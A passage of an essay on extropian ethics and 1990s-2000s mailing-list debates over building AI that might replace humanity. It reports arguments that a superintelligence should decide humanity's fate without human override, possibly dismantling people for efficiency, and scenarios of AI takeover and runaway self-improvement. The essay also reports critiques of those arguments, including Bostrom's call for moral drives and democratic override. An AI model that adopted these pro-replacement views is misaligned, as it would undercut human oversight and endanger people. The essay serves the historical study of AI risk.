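If extropy is the only good and amounts of it add up, the scientist should go ahead. Dan Fabulich drew this conclusion in June 1998, when Bryan Moss asked the list what makes something unethical. Fabulich wrote that there was no specific extropian answer, but that an extreme one would be that the right action is whichever maximises extropy. Extropians would then have to kill, steal, torture or kill themselves whenever doing so raised universal extropy even slightly. He thought many of them would reject the rule, because extropy was good but perhaps not the only important thing.

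Moss objected that Fabulich was judging one moral theory by the standards of another. Fabulich replied that he was pointing out that most Extropians already considered such acts wrong, and so evidently did not support "a strong consequentialist version of extropianism". He was not trying to refute the rule. This is reasonable evidence of what members believed, though it is one member's impression and not a survey. Sandberg gave a similar answer when Nick Bostrom asked him what he meant by saying that his complexity ethic worked quite well. He wrote that most ethical systems in use overlap, and that practically none of them permits killing or stealing. This is more reassuring about everyday conduct than about the scientist, because systems that agree in familiar situations diverge in strange ones.

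A person-centred reading does not automatically protect the victim either. Fabulich himself preferred the utilitarian rule of maximising the total well-being and the total number of all people. He conceded that this rule might require torturing one person if that would make a hundred others positively elated, though he doubted that such situations arise. The victim is at risk under any rule that only maximises a total, whether of extropy or of happiness. To protect her, an Extropian must hold that each person has a claim that gains to others cannot outweigh.

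More seems to hold this. His ban on coercion for the good of the whole covers the case as exactly as a general rule could. But the reason he gives for the ban doesn't fully support it. Killing one woman in secret would not breed ignorance or weaken anybody else's sense of responsibility, so someone who accepted the ban only for that reason would have to consider an exception.

The verdict would change if she volunteered. More defends the freedom to take risks with one's own life, so she could offer herself. But she would have no duty to do so, because benevolence as he defines it requires no self-sacrifice. Anyone who thought that extropy must always increase would have to call it her duty.

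### A brilliant civilisation with none of us in it

Suppose that machines descended from today's computers spread across the galaxy. They prove theorems, compose symphonies and improve themselves every year. Everyone alive today has died, and no humans remain.

A process-centred Extropian would see this outcome as a triumph, and would care how it came about only if a gentler route would have produced more progress. Someone who cares about people now alive would see it as a disaster if the machines had killed those people. If they had died of old age before medicine could help, it would be the ordinary failure that Extropians had hoped to avoid, and the machines' symphonies would not make up for it.

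For those who value persons of any kind, the answer depends on whether the machines have a point of view. If they don't, the galaxy's theorems and symphonies matter to nobody. If they do, the galaxy contains an enormous number of persons leading excellent lives, and Fabulich's rule, which counts both well-being and numbers, could favour the machines even over the survival of everyone alive today.

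The 2013 essay covers this in more detail than the Principles. More writes there that transhumanists typically judge a being by its own qualities, not its species, and that creatures with similar levels of "sapience, sentience, and personhood" have similar status, whether they are humans, animals, cyborgs, aliens or machine intelligences. Conscious machines would therefore have moral status too. But equal status does not make persons interchangeable. A neighbour's child has the same status as one's own, yet nobody concludes that the death of one makes no difference as long as the other thrives. More's account of death also suggests this, because he locates the loss in the person who can no longer experience or create anything, and a later person's happiness does not restore what that person lost.

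The 1996 Principles support conflicting judgements of a civilisation of machines that has replaced humanity. If the machines killed anybody, they broke the ban on coercion. If they did not, their civilisation fits the definition of extropianism perfectly, since extropy has increased on a vast scale. But it does not fit the future that More describes in his closing paragraphs, where "we" become posthuman and then generate more extropy, because it includes none of us. Readers in 1996 had little reason to notice this difference between the definition and the closing paragraphs.

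### The merger that kept the question out of sight

The Principles gave little reason to choose between persons and progress. In version 2.6, More predicts that people will evolve together with the products of their minds and end by "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis", which will make them abler and freer. If that happens, whatever makes the technology more intelligent also makes people more intelligent, and the beings who benefit from progress are the same ones who carry it forward.

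More describes technology throughout as an extension of human intellect and will, and he lists artificial intelligence among the things that will speed up people's own transformation. He originally wrote that people would merge with their intelligent technology, which left it unclear what would come out of the merger. In 1998 he changed this to "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves", which fits the person-centred reading better because the people still exist afterwards and have acquired the technology.

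The merger reconciles the two readings only if brains and machines can join and the person survives the joining. On More's own theory, survival depends on how quickly they join and on whose values govern the result. Merged minds must also keep up with entirely artificial minds, or the most intelligent parts of civilisation will again be separate from the people who merged.

The assumption no longer holds if people build AI separately from human brains. Its designers do not have to connect it to a nervous system, preserve anyone's memories or wait for a patient to absorb each change, so there is some reason to expect them to finish before anyone trying to join an equally intelligent machine to a living brain. The result could be extremely intelligent, orderly and capable of improvement, and so have a great deal of extropy, without making any human better off. Bostrom described such a machine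 on the list in August 1997. It would try to organise as much matter as possible in whatever way it considered most valuable. Bostrom added that, apart from strategic or ethical reasons, it would not care whether something else had already organised that matter in an inferior way.

Even a successful merger would not include everybody, because More lets individuals stay as they are and some will, like those in the contented town. Extropy then keeps growing among their enhanced neighbours, and the two readings differ on how much the unenhanced should count.

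The Institute's FAQ doesn't answer this directly. It lists a question about extropes' views on the dangers of machine intelligence, biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology, but the answer is blank. Several other answers are also blank, so this seems more like unfinished work than evasion. The entry on wilderness comes closest to offering guidance. In it, the Extropy Institute says that posthumans will have the power to let the Earth keep its wild places, and compares this to not pulling down the Louvre to make room for flats. It argues that living wilderness is rare, that raw materials are plentiful elsewhere, and that wilderness is one of the two most complex examples of spontaneous order known, the other being the human mind and its cultural products. Unenhanced people might survive on the same grounds, but they would be kept because they were rare and interesting. The FAQ also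 describes preserving wilderness as "one value among many", and most people would want stronger protection than that for their children.

### Rights as limits on the goal

One way to reconcile the readings is to treat extropy as the goal and individual rights as limits on how anyone may pursue it. Philosophers call such limits side constraints. For example, a shopkeeper who wants to make as much money as possible may not rob his customers, however profitable that would be.

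More's writings give this proposal good support. In version 2.6 he recommends a benevolent attitude towards all who "respect our rights", and during the 1998 revision he told Fabulich that he wanted it to be abundantly obvious that Extropians did not pursue their goals through coercion or central control. The proposal also gives clear answers. The townspeople may stop improving, the scientist may not kill the woman, and the machines may not exterminate anybody.

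It does not specify who has rights or how strong those rights are. In his 2013 sentence, More gives similar status to creatures with similar levels of personhood, but he does not say what follows when the levels are very different. If status keeps rising with intelligence, a superintelligence's status might be as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. If everyone past some threshold has the same status, as most believers in human rights assume about humans, then we are safe in principle. More would have to choose between these views, but he does not do so in the essay. The 2003 version of the Principles adds another difficulty because More forbids coercion only of "mature, sound minds". The exception presumably allows parents to restrain small children, but a machine that thought about us as we think about toddlers could claim it too.

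Rights also do little to rule out replacement without violence. Suppose machines can earn more from a field by covering it with solar panels than a farmer can by growing wheat. They offer a higher rent, the landowner accepts, and food becomes more expensive. Landowners grow rich, while people with only their labour to sell may be unable to afford food. Or suppose people enjoy the company of machines so much that they stop having children. Nobody in either case has broken a rule against coercion. If extropy is still the goal, an Extropian should be pleased with the outcome, and if it is not, the limits do not define what the goal is.

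The Principles also leave a gap on risks to other people. More writes that people should be free to weigh the dangers of experiments on themselves. But an inventor might build a machine that has one chance in twenty of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is an average of 400 million deaths, and the inventor has asked nobody's permission. A strict defender of rights could say that imposing such a risk is itself coercion, and could cite More's exception for self-protection to justify stopping the inventor. Someone else could point out that every new technology puts strangers at some risk, so banning all such risk would end progress. The Principles neither set an acceptable level of risk nor explain how to find one, so they don't settle this disagreement.

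Finally, the limits protect people only from those who accept them. In an argument on the list about an "extropian ethic", Yudkowsky said he preferred to think that any two sufficiently intelligent beings would cooperate. Even if he was right, humans might not be intelligent enough for superintelligences to cooperate with them.

### A network with no highest value

More, however, saw the Principles as a network of ideas with no ultimate value behind it. If he was right, neither persons nor progress came first, because each value supports the others and none is there merely for the sake of another. Longer lives, for example, give people time to become wise, wise people look after their institutions better, and better institutions support the research that lengthens lives.

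It is more accurate to say that the Extropians held several values without ranking them, as most people probably do. Someone can love her family, her work and the truth without deciding which matters most. This also explains why More could answer Burkhead as he did, and why the Institute could say in its FAQ that extropy does not offer a complete moral system. In his 2013 essay, More leaves the matter equally open, writing that transhumanists may base their ethics on consequences, duties or virtues. He thought that a pure ethics of duty was uncommon, that many transhumanists since the Extropians had relied on virtue, and that some prominent ones had more recently become utilitarians.

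But those theories disagree about the cases above. A utilitarian who counts machines as persons may welcome a civilisation of happy machines in our place, while somebody who believes in strict duties will refuse to kill even one person to bring it about. Both are transhumanists by More's account. People can follow a network of values while those values agree, but with no highest value they have to rely on judgment when the values conflict. Judgment can be good enough for choosing between a career and a friendship, because people have long experience of such choices and can often repair a mistake. But nobody has experience of deciding whether to create a successor to humanity, and a mistake there might be permanent.

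Virtue ethics helps a little more, because it lets us consider what sort of person would build the machine. The Principles describe the character they are meant to encourage. That character already includes benevolence in version 2.6, and in version 3.0 More adds an appreciation of "the value in other selves". Someone like that would not build a machine likely to kill the neighbours. However, the same character is bold, welcomes profound innovation and regards timidity as unworthy. Two people with all these virtues could still disagree about whether to switch the machine on, since one might refuse out of concern for her neighbours while the other went ahead because he was ashamed to hesitate.

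## What did extropians say about AI that might replace people?

Members of the Extropians mailing list argued for years about whether to switch on an AI that might replace people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the argument in 1996 at seventeen, wanted to build one as soon as possible. By 1998 he was willing to accept the result even if everybody died. Most of those who replied to him also hoped for minds far beyond human ones, but they wanted to survive and have such minds themselves.

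### Leaving it to the Powers

In late 1996 some members were discussing what it would cost to revive a cryonics patient. Yudkowsky told them the cost would be effectively zero, because revival would happen after the Singularity. His comment started a thread called "Singularity-worship", in which one member warned that the idea could lead to cultishness and passivity.

On 2 December Yudkowsky defended himself by sorting problems into two groups. He said people should work on enhancing intelligence, nanotechnology, faster computers and AI, because these would bring about the Singularity, and should leave everything after it to the Powers. He thought the Singularity was almost certainly a good thing, and he considered it obvious that the Powers would be ethical.

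He reasoned that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do. He had once spent days writing a program while taking Prozac, which he said switched off his creative abilities. After he stopped taking the drug, he fixed the program's bugs in about fifteen minutes. He argued that a mind hundreds of times better still would need only seconds to solve anything the list was worrying about. This is some reason to think that Powers could solve human problems, but not that they would want to.

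Yudkowsky wrote that human lives would not lose value in the presence of Powers, since the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. Within hours, on 3 December, Damien Sullivan asked who was doing the valuing. He put an almost infinite value on his own life and a fairly low one on the lives of a million strangers, and he presumed they felt the same way about him. The arrival of Powers would not change how he valued himself, "but what's their value of my life?" He added that, to him, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him.

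Sullivan also doubted that Powers would be incomprehensible. He borrowed an example from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which describes two imaginary programming languages. BlooP can repeat a step only a number of times fixed in advance, while FlooP has no such limit and can compute anything that any computer can. There may be no further language, GlooP, that surpasses FlooP as far as FlooP surpasses BlooP. Sullivan suggested that humans could already be at the level of FlooP. Powers would then invent things that people never would in any practical length of time, but people could understand the results, at least in theory. He admitted that he couldn't be sure, but if he was right, people had less excuse for leaving ethics to the Powers.

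### "Giving birth to something greater"

Two years later Yudkowsky accepted much of Sullivan's worry but kept his own conclusion. He did so during two weeks of open debate on the list about Vinge's idea, which Robin Hanson had arranged as part of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, dated 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had once been sure the Powers would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, because "simple efficiency may require it".

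He was ready to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and everybody else. He argued that humanity would certainly die within a billion years anyway, and that it was not so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater". His dedication hardly depended on whether the chance of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

A member who called himself den Otter wanted transhumanists to get rich, set up a laboratory and raise themselves to superintelligence before anyone built an AI. Yudkowsky replied on 8 September that enhancing brains would take at least a decade, and that the first enhanced people would then build AIs anyway, because designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one. He also trusted humans even less than AIs. Four days later he told Hal Finney that a few specially enhanced people might write the last lines of code, but "we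 will not actually be the Singularity". His forecast did not include the merger of people with their technology that More described.

### Why build something that might kill you?

In December 1998 several members pressed Yudkowsky for his reasons. He reasoned that if nothing matters, no choice can be a mistake. Let p be the probability that something has real value. The expected value of an action is p times its value if something matters, plus (1 − p) times zero. Since p multiplies the value of every action, the better of two actions is the same whether p is 1% or 99%. Yudkowsky concluded that he could act as if life had a meaning without having to prove it.

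He didn't know what the meaning of life was, and he thought nobody else did either. But he believed a superintelligence could probably work it out and would then do what was right, so creating one was worthwhile whatever the meaning turned out to be.

The argument treats moral questions as having answers independent of anyone's opinion, as questions in physics do. Finney asked how anybody could single out one moral system from the infinitely many possible ones, and whether absolute morality really existed. Yudkowsky replied on 4 December that the only honest answer was "I don't know". In January 1999 he wrote that he did not necessarily believe in objective morality, but that acting as if it existed was his best course.

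On this view, the wish to survive counts for little. On 2 December, Yudkowsky (1998) told a member named Paul Hughes (not the sociologist James Hughes) that people who put survival first are embracing "genetic puppet strings" and serving evolution's goals instead of their own. Hughes asked whether he would prefer the higher intelligence to grow out of people or to come from outside them. Yudkowsky said it made no difference to him as long as the intelligence existed, and that once it did, he would have handed over the responsibility.

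Yudkowsky went furthest two days later, on 4 December, when he wrote to Hughes that he was willing to default to the opinions of superintelligence, and would not change this decision even if he knew it would result in "our death". Assuming that meaning and reality exist, he was 98% sure that the Singularity was a good thing but only 40% sure that human awareness was. He put the chance of a Singularity happening between 30% and 80%, and said he would still want it even if the chance were 30%.

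In the same message, Yudkowsky denied that he had ever proposed to exterminate humanity himself. Given humanity's dismal record, he thought that only a superintelligence should decide whether an end justifies such means. He also said he would hardly be disillusioned if people could grow slowly into Powers. He imagined going back in time with the power to cause or prevent the Cro-Magnons' extermination of the Neanderthals, and could not decide which to do.

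Yudkowsky's view resembles the process-centred reading of the Principles, but people who hold that reading already believe that the growth of intelligence is good, while Yudkowsky wanted a greater intelligence to find out what is good. If it had concluded that human lives matter most, he would have accepted that too. This would have been little comfort to anyone on the list, since they would have had no say in what it concluded.

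### Hughes and Bostrom object

Hughes answered on 6 December with an example from *Star Trek*. The Borg absorb other species into a collective mind in pursuit of what they call Perfection, and their technology is much closer to the Singularity than ours. Hughes asked whether Yudkowsky would let the Borg assimilate him if they arrived that day. Hughes said he would resist, in the hope of becoming, on his own terms, something like an Organian, a being of higher intelligence. He granted that either path might have an infinite payoff. But the Organian path would preserve his own awareness, and he was more certain of that awareness than of any argument about the Singularity.

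Yudkowsky had already answered part of this. He had pointed out that being sure of something does not make it valuable, since he was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, yet everyone preferred superintelligence. He was right, but Hughes was choosing between two routes to higher intelligence and had good reason to prefer the one he expected to survive. Hughes also complained that "good" was too vague a word, since an atomic bomb is more powerful than a firecracker but not necessarily better.

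Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, disputed the premise that nobody knows what is right. Bostrom wrote on 4 December that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some simple moral truths, they don't have to leave every moral question to a superintelligence. Bostrom felt fairly sure that it would be right to wait a year if doing so greatly increased the chance that everybody then alive would survive.

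Yudkowsky replied the same day that he did not know torture was wrong, though he was at least 90% sure that it was not right and would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He thought that if protecting human survival was the right thing to do, the superintelligences would recognise this for themselves. If morality did not bind them at all, there would be a "REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out without trying it.

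That is the weakest step in his argument. The calculation with p removes only the possibility that nothing matters. Something could still matter without a superintelligence caring about it, in which case building one could destroy whatever was valuable, and nobody could repeat the experiment. Bostrom made much the same point. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it would be motivated to act on this was a separate question, because some very intelligent humans are very wicked. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival.

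On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He imagined that an AI whose makers had defined "human" too rigidly might keep people alive for trillions of years, screaming without end, and forbid them to upload or even relieve their boredom. He thought an AI should seek correct answers instead of a particular set of answers, and that making sure it was kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop, though they might get run over trying to slow it down.

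Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that he would rather climb on as early as possible and get into the driver's seat. He suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision, to guard against rigid definitions. He argued that the universe had enough resources to be generous to a few people who refused to upload, and that protecting them would be sensible insurance in case human life turned out to have great moral value. He would not vote to engineer "our own martyrdom", even if it was slightly immoral to favour humans.

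Yudkowsky was right to fear a badly written rule, and Bostrom admitted that a mistake might be fatal. But leaving out human survival is also a design choice, and Yudkowsky could only hope that a mind built that way would turn out well.

### "Just Say No"

In January 1999 Chris Wolcomb argued that the Singularity was a direct assault on his freedom and proposed an Anti-Singularity Party. He expected people to object that the party would take away the freedom to build AI. He saw no difference between taking away that freedom and letting the builders create something that would assimilate him or weed him out.

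On 16 January Anders Sandberg partly agreed with Wolcomb. He found the list's version of the Singularity surprisingly defeatist and collectivist, because people who turned a complex historical process into one inevitable event gave up trying to control their own lives. But he thought Wolcomb had strayed from the fairly libertarian views in the Principles, since initiating force to stop others from initiating force was "a notoriously tricky subject". He suggested that individuals enhance themselves enough to resist any larger mind that tried to absorb them.

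In a post of 17 January, a writer whose name is missing from the archive draws the opposite lesson from extropian philosophy. The writer imagines reptilian minds horrified at the prospect of being dominated by mammalian ones. Humans, whose brains contain both layers, are glad of the addition. The writer concludes that extropians should "embrace and extend", even if their present minds become a small part of something larger. This is a fair answer to someone who is afraid of joining a greater mind, but it doesn't address replacement by a separate machine, because the reptilian mind in the story survives as part of the mammalian one.

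Wolcomb softened his position within days, and by 19 January he wanted everybody, extropian or not, to take responsibility for how people made seed AIs, programs that would improve their own intelligence. J. R. Molloy then suggested that a sane AI would threaten humanity more than an insane one, because human cultures were themselves insane. Yudkowsky wrote on 26 January that he would side with the AIs if things were really that bad, though he thought humans had got a few things right and that a sane AI would share these. Molloy agreed the next day that siding with the AIs was sane, and said a sane AI inspired more confidence in him than most people he saw in everyday life.

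### Den Otter's race

On 25 March 1999, Den Otter made the individualist case for delaying the Singularity. He wrote that the only acceptable Singularity was one in which you personally transcend, because any other Power, whether it began as a human or an AI, would be unpredictable and have you entirely at its mercy. A rational person would therefore accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until they could become a Power themselves. Den Otter expected every libertarian and anarchist to agree. He didn't care whether morality was objective, and would ignore it if it required him to die.

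Yudkowsky based his case for speed on his forecasts. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic estimate was that an AI could raise itself to superintelligence in 2020, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought a human could not become the first Power until about 2040, because that would take far better nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world. In his reply the same day, he preferred to gamble on the benevolence of a Power, because "goo", tiny machines that copy themselves by consuming everything around them, would certainly not spare him. Den Otter wanted to escape to Mars and continue research on uploading there. Yudkowsky thought this impractical, and asked why he should help build a colony if only den Otter was going to transcend.

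Yudkowsky then argued from den Otter's own premise that only one human can ever become a Power. If so, an average person's chance is one in six billion, and everyone has a reason to sabotage everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that even den Otter's chance could be no better than one in a hundred. If an AI had, for illustration, a one in ten chance of being friendly and upgrading everybody, a selfish person would be ten times better off with the AI than in the race. This is a good answer to den Otter on his own terms, but it compares building an AI quickly only with a free-for-all. Bostrom's proposal to take time and build the AI carefully was better than either.

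The urgency also came from a forecast that proved wrong. Nobody fought a war with nanotechnology before 2015 or built the self-copying machines that Yudkowsky feared, so a member who had followed den Otter's advice and waited would not have been harmed by either.

Later on 25 March, Yudkowsky treated the question more evenly in a message to Lee Daniel Crocker. He wrote that a mature Power might still depend on what it had been at the start, which would be a reason to begin with a human, but that a newly enhanced human might run amok. He was more concerned about the human running amok, and mentioned den Otter as an example.

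### Uploading first

By July 1999 den Otter had a less solitary plan, which was to upload everyone involved in a project at the same moment so that nobody would get ahead. On 23 July Yudkowsky called this suggestion "bordering on the absurd". He expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060, so he argued that den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years and stop anyone from writing an AI for 40. Den Otter replied the next day that 25 and 20 years would be enough, since only the first group had to upload in time, and some of them might choose to uplift the rest later. He said he would use an AI only if everything else failed. Yudkowsky had just repeated that his first allegiance was not to humanity, so den Otter asked what he hoped to achieve by being willing to kill everyone on Earth, including himself.

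Den Otter did little to defend other people's interests either. He proposed testing uploading on animals and then on humans, preferably ones who did not grasp uploading's full potential. Yudkowsky asked whether he planned to grab random derelicts off the street. People who don't understand an experiment can hardly consent to it, so the proposal fits badly with More's rejection of coercion.

Eugene Leitl wanted uploading to come before AI and to be available to more than a select group. In a post on 1 May 2001, he explained why he thought AI would probably be easier. Computers were improving much faster than software, so a growing share of their capacity went unused. Somebody could use artificial evolution to breed programs that exploited this capacity, then release one into the network by accident or on purpose. Humans might soon die as a side effect of the "metabolism" of the new ecology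 that resulted, as earlier forms of life may have done. Uploading was harder because nobody knew how to simplify a brain, so a computer would have to imitate its neurons in detail, which would be slow and use a lot of power. An AI bred for the same hardware would be many orders of magnitude more efficient.

Leitl proposed that people convert themselves, first into uploads and then into more efficient forms, until nobody could tell them from the AIs and there was no weaker group left to wipe out. He recognized that some people would refuse, and wondered whether to upload them against their will and give them a day or two to decide whether to end their lives. He also thought the most advanced uploads might tire of waiting for the others, "in which case we're dead meat, too". So his plan replaced the danger from AI with a danger from other uploads. It also needed someone to hold back the easier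 technology until the harder one was ready.

Yudkowsky attacked this last point on 9 June 2002, when Leitl was calling for a ban on research into AI that could improve itself without limit. He asked how anyone would stop somebody from building an AI in a basement if computers were powerful enough to upload millions of people. He argued that attempts to slow research would hold back universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. Leitl had once sketched a scenario in which a few uploads would refrain from enhancing themselves while they scanned millions of people and distributed them in storage around the solar system. But he did not want anyone to take it as a serious plan, and he admitted that he had no specific alternative. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about feasibility, but Leitl also objected that he would not trust anyone "who goes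 on two legs" to build a runaway AI, and that objection did not depend on having a plan.

### How typical were these views?

In the July 1999 thread, a member named Paul complained that he and den Otter, who both preferred enhancing people to building AI, seemed to be in the minority. He wrote that most people on the list worshipped Moravec and Minsky. Most of those who answered Yudkowsky in the threads disagreed with him, which suggests the opposite. But Paul could still have been right, since people who agree with a post have less reason to reply to it.

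Fewer than twenty of the list's hundreds of readers took part in these exchanges, and nobody polled the rest. People joined because they already liked such subjects, and the few who wrote at length about AI were a self-selected group within the list. The cryonicists whom McClellan met in Culver City may have held different views or none. The posts also cannot show what ordinary people would have thought of a vote on their replacement.

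According to a comment on the LessWrong post *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the surviving archive covers 1996 to 2003, so it lacks the first five years of the list. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom recalled an unmoderated forum with occasional interesting ideas and a lot of silly, mistaken or offensive material, and said he had contributed some of each. Yudkowsky ended many of his posts with a disclaimer that he wasn't telling readers everything he thought he knew. A single message is therefore weak evidence of anyone's settled opinion, though Yudkowsky repeated his position to several people over many months.

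The threads show that the Principles did not settle the matter, since Wolcomb and Sandberg appealed to self-direction and the anonymous writer to self-transformation. Hardly anyone objected that machines could never surpass people or defended the human species for its own sake. Hughes, Bostrom, den Otter and Leitl all wanted to become posthuman, and they disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether they themselves would be part of that future. Some were frightened. Andrew Lias told Leitl in October 2000 that he would probably lobby to prevent the Singularity, or at least delay it, if he saw a viable way. He saw none, so he hoped to be an early adopter of self-enhancement.

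### The views that had "remained constant"

In January 2001 another member, Jim Fehlinger, said Yudkowsky had stated many times that humanity's ultimate fate did not matter as long as it survived long enough to create a superintelligence. Fehlinger suspected that this attitude helped to alarm people such as Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had recently warned of the dangers of new technology. Dale Johnstone defended Yudkowsky. He was sure that by "humanity" Yudkowsky had meant "human-ness", and that Yudkowsky cared about the people then living.

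On 16 January Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for putting it perfectly. He acknowledged that he had changed his position quite a bit, but said he had held three views since the day he first heard the word "Singularity": that one of its primary moral purposes was to stop the deaths of 150,000 people a day, that humanity and the Singularity had no conflict of interest, and that people should get rid of any part of human-ness that turned out to be a bad idea.

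The point about deaths does not match what he wrote in December 1998. He mentioned the same figure to Bostrom, but only to ask whether Bostrom meant that they should push harder. In the same message he said that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because humanity might wipe itself out first. He hoped his grandparents would live to see the Singularity, but he would not go so far as to say that he was hurrying for people's sake. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 billion people would die during a thousand-year delay, so someone whose main purpose was to prevent those deaths could not be indifferent to it.

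His claim about conflicts of interest is partly true. In 1998 he had told Hughes that a rapid Singularity was best even from humanity's perspective, because a slow one would leave more time for somebody to destroy the world. He therefore saw no conflict over what people should do next. But he plainly saw one over what might happen afterwards, since he had accepted that the Powers might dismantle everyone for the sake of efficiency. Declaring that his first allegiance was not to humanity would also have been pointless if humanity's interests could never conflict with what he put first. Only his readiness to discard parts of human-ness is fully consistent with the earlier posts.

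Johnstone's defence therefore fails for 1998, when Yudkowsky had written of the painful death of people he loved. Fehlinger was nearly right about that year, but "of no consequence" is too strong, because Yudkowsky was undecided about the Neanderthals. Fehlinger's description was also out of date by 2001, when Yudkowsky thought that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity and that making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort. He had previously rejected both ideas. Yudkowsky's memory fits 1996 better than 1998, because he first expected ethical Powers to save and upgrade him. He seems to have overlooked the period in between.

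### Friendly AI and the later account

If friendliness takes effort, a superintelligence could turn out unfriendly unless somebody works out how to prevent it. Yudkowsky wrote nearly three hundred pages on the problem in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He still wanted to avoid the rigid rules he had feared in 1998. In 2002 he explained to Leitl that a Friendly AI would study its programmers' moral judgements, work out the process that produced and improved them, and adopt that process without whatever was peculiar to the programmers. The programmers would serve as a sample of humanity and have no privileged position, so if Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, the AI should listen to Leitl. Yudkowsky was now proposing to use human morality as a starting point, though in 1998 he had told Bostrom that it might be wrong as well as arbitrary.

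Yudkowsky later described his mistake in a series of essays from September 2008, now on the website LessWrong. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that as a boy he prized intelligence above everything, partly because his parents kept telling him that experience mattered more. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he dismissed the question as denial. He thought intelligence obviously had a great deal to do with ethics, since nobody can explain even a simple puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee, and he concluded that superintelligence must imply "supermorality". The premise is reasonable, but intelligence could be necessary for morality without being sufficient.

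Yudkowsky's upbringing also made him slow to listen to warnings. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he describes reading a book at age nine that defended technology against the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. He came away picturing scientists and engineers on one side and people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines on the other. When he began to think about AI, he was "allergized" against anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits.

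Yudkowsky came to think the argument of the 1990s failed because he "took a mysterious view of morality", as he writes in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he identifies the flaw as treating "right" as if it meant the same as an argument that would compel any mind. Anyone who assumes this will expect every superintelligence to do what is right. Bostrom had rejected that assumption in 1998, when he separated knowing what is good from wanting to do it.

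Yudkowsky's view changed gradually. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that by 2000 he was working full time on how to give an AI a morality, and that this mattered more than his reasons for starting. At first he treated the work as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless, which let him abandon his old view a little at a time. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final break to 2003. He wrote these essays to teach a lesson about error, so they may make the story neater than it was, but the posts of 1996 to 2002 support the outline. In December 2004 he mentioned in passing on another mailing list that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that he met More, Sandberg and Vita-More online to debate AI again. By then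 he had become one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence.

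## Why did Max More and other gradualists favour going ahead with AI?

Max More thought machine intelligence would improve over years or decades, and that companies, laws and habits would slow its effects and give people time to improve themselves alongside it. Someone who believes this can expect to catch most mistakes while they are still small, and will worry more about what people lose by waiting. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected an AI to go quickly from human level to overwhelming power, both when he welcomed the prospect and after he came to fear it.

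### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

More made his case in September 1998, in the debate Robin Hanson had arranged about Vernor Vinge's idea. Vinge had suggested that the human era might end within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or even a day or two.

More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He granted that running a human-level mind faster would be easy but argued that speed doesn't add ability, repeating Vinge's remark that a very fast dog still can't play chess. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence, he argued, and had not used it to reach a higher level. A fast machine would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought a few such machines would make little difference, while millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no sudden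 break.

The comparison with human scientists is the weak point, because a program might be able to copy itself, edit the copy and test it within hours, which a scientist can't do with her own brain. Yudkowsky replied to More and Hanson in *Singularity Analysis*, where he argued from a specific design for a seed AI.

Hanson's objection is more general because it applies even to a machine that can edit itself. He pointed out that people who expect an explosion assume each improvement is as hard as the last. Suppose each improvement makes the AI twice as good at research, and the first takes a year. If all are equally hard, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many fit into two years. But if each is twice as hard as the last, every improvement takes a year and progress stays steady. If each is three times as hard, progress slows down.

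Hanson thought improvement usually does get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Students learn how to learn, yet extra years of schooling eventually add less to what they can produce. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, but chips had not improved any faster because they had become harder to design. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that the expectation of runaway self-improvement rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

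Many experts once agreed with More about the timing. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s that was reposted online in 2025, found that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. These answers predate today's systems, so they are better evidence of what experts used to think than of what will happen.

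### Friction and adaptation

More next argued that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would change the world gradually. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, in which a superintelligence could act without waiting for anyone.

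More returned to the subject in June 2025 in *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, adding the slow spread of electric power, differences between countries' regulations, and people's distrust of new technology. He gives the example of customer management software, which works well only if salespeople trust one another enough to share their leads. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar case, also based on how slowly people adopted earlier technologies.

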